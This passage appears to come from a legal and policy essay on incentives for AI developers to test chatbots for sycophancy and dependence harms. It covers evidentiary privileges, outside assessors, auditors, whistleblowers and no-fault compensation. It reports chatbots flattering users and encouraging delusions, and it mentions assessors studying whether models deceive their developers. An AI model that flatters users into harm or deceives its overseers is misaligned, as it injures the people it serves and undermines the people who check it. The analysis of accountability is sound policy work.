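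California's courts can't create the privilege because state law leaves new privileges to the legislature. A state appeals court refused to recognize it for this reason in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996). OpenAI therefore has little chance of using it to withhold ordinary evaluations from the families suing in San Francisco.

The main objection is that these protections can shelter a company that tests its product and ignores the result. With a broad enough privilege, Ford could have kept the Pinto crash tests from the jury. Complete immunity would be worse, because the developer in the earlier example, once it had paid for the test, would have no legal reason to pay $60 million for the fix.

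Congress partly addressed this problem for hospitals in 2005 by protecting the safety analyses they send to approved patient safety organizations, while still letting patients get their own medical records. A similar rule for chatbots could protect researchers' discussions but leave test results and conversation logs available. It might make researchers more candid, but it wouldn't remove much of the reward for not measuring, because a company worried about a slide showing a 22% failure rate would still have to worry about that result. Protecting the results too would deprive injured users of some of the best evidence of what happened to them.

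The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the part of a civil penalty that reflects how serious a violation was if the company discovers the violation through its own systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60. The agency can still take any profit the company made by breaking the law.

A chatbot law could copy this by barring punitive damages for a flaw if the developer found, reported and fixed it within a set time, while users still received full compensation. This would matter most in the weeks between the bad test result and the fix, when only a developer that has tested knows about the flaw. Sycophancy is a matter of degree, though, so someone would have to decide whether a fall in the failure rate from 24% to 9% counts as a fix. Developers would also still have a reason not to test, because the results would give already injured users better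 evidence for their claims.

### Outside assessors and auditors

A developer has less control over what it learns if outsiders can investigate its models themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

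Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, and METR and Apollo Research are best known for studying whether models can act autonomously or deceive their developers. Unless the scope covers flattery or dependence, the assessors could learn nothing about the injuries in the lawsuits, however good their work is. A developer that allows outside assessment also creates more evidence about itself than a competitor that doesn't. Assessment may improve its reputation and safety, but no law rewards the developer for allowing it.

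Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31. If all six do so, none gains by being the only one without an auditor. But the minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start before anyone has decided what they should check.

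Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory picked and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies that hire their own auditors will be closer to the arrangement that produced the false reports.

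### Does an outsider's report give the company knowledge?

Under the ordinary rule, a company has knowledge of what a report contains once the assessor delivers it to an employee whose job is to deal with such findings, even if the assessor is an outsider. The company can disagree with the report, and an executive with sensible reasons for disagreeing may not have believed that the model was dangerous. But the executive couldn't plausibly claim that nobody had raised the possibility.

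An independent assessor's unreported suspicions probably wouldn't count as the company's knowledge. A company generally counts as knowing what its agents know, meaning people who act on its behalf and under its control. A consultant the company hires to test a model may be an agent, but an assessor who chooses what to publish and answers to the public probably isn't. Independence therefore makes it harder to attribute an assessor's private knowledge to the company, even though it makes the assessor's report more convincing. An agreement could solve this by requiring assessors to report serious dangers to a named executive immediately, before they publish.

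If that executive also sets corporate policy, the warning could support punitive damages in California. Georgetown Law proposes that companies name the executives responsible for sycophancy and document who authorized each release. This would make it much less likely that only a junior researcher sees a warning. A company might resist the proposal for that reason, so it would remove the advantage of keeping senior people uninformed only if it were compulsory.

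A published report also affects other developers. If METR showed that a common training method made models encourage delusions, every company using that method would find it harder to argue that the danger was unknowable. Outside research is therefore the best answer to a company that doesn't measure, because the company can't stop the danger from becoming known.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell regulators about a test that managers refused to run, which an outside assessor may never hear of. SB 53 protects employees who make some kinds of reports, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that these cover dangers resulting from a catastrophic risk and violations of SB 53. The law would usually not protect an employee who reports that managers cancelled a sycophancy test. Other California law protects employees who report what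 they reasonably believe is a crime or other legal violation, so the employee would be safer reporting that the company had lied to customers about the model than reporting that the model was dangerous.

SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and generally to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law overall but counts its secure reporting channel among its strengths. If lawmakers extended the system to cover sycophancy and dependence, an employee's warning would reach people senior enough for their knowledge to matter for punitive damages, and a company that ignored the warning would find it hard to argue that its leaders never received it.

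Whistleblower protection makes it riskier to block a study, but it doesn't make anyone propose one. Georgetown Law would add clear instructions for staff and contractors on how to report unaddressed concerns to regulators without retaliation, which would help a researcher whose manager rejects a study.

### Compensation without proof of knowledge

If a developer must compensate victims regardless of what it knew, ignorance doesn't reduce what it owes, and testing can help it prevent expensive injuries. California's design-defect rules already work this way if a court treats the chatbot as a product. MacCarthy's *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* also suggests treating a chatbot as if it were the company's agent. He points to a Canadian case in which Air Canada had to honor its chatbot's mistaken advice about refunds. The passenger didn't have to prove that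 anyone at the airline knew the advice was wrong.

Air Canada's chatbot gave one customer a wrong answer, and the loss was easy to trace to it. It is much harder to show that months of flattery from a chatbot caused a breakdown, so a developer could still gain by not studying whether flattery does such harm. This kind of liability works much better alongside the European presumptions, which let a court rule for the victim when the science is incomplete but the claim is likely to be true.

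Americans for Responsible Innovation also describes a no-fault fund that would pay victims quickly without a lawsuit. The United States has used one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a tax on each dose. A fund for chatbots would remove much of developers' fear that their test results could be used as evidence at trial. But if every developer paid the same amount per user, a company that reduced injuries would pay as much per user as one that ignored them. To reward testing, the fund would have to charge safer developers less and charge the highest rate to those that couldn't show how safe their chatbots were.
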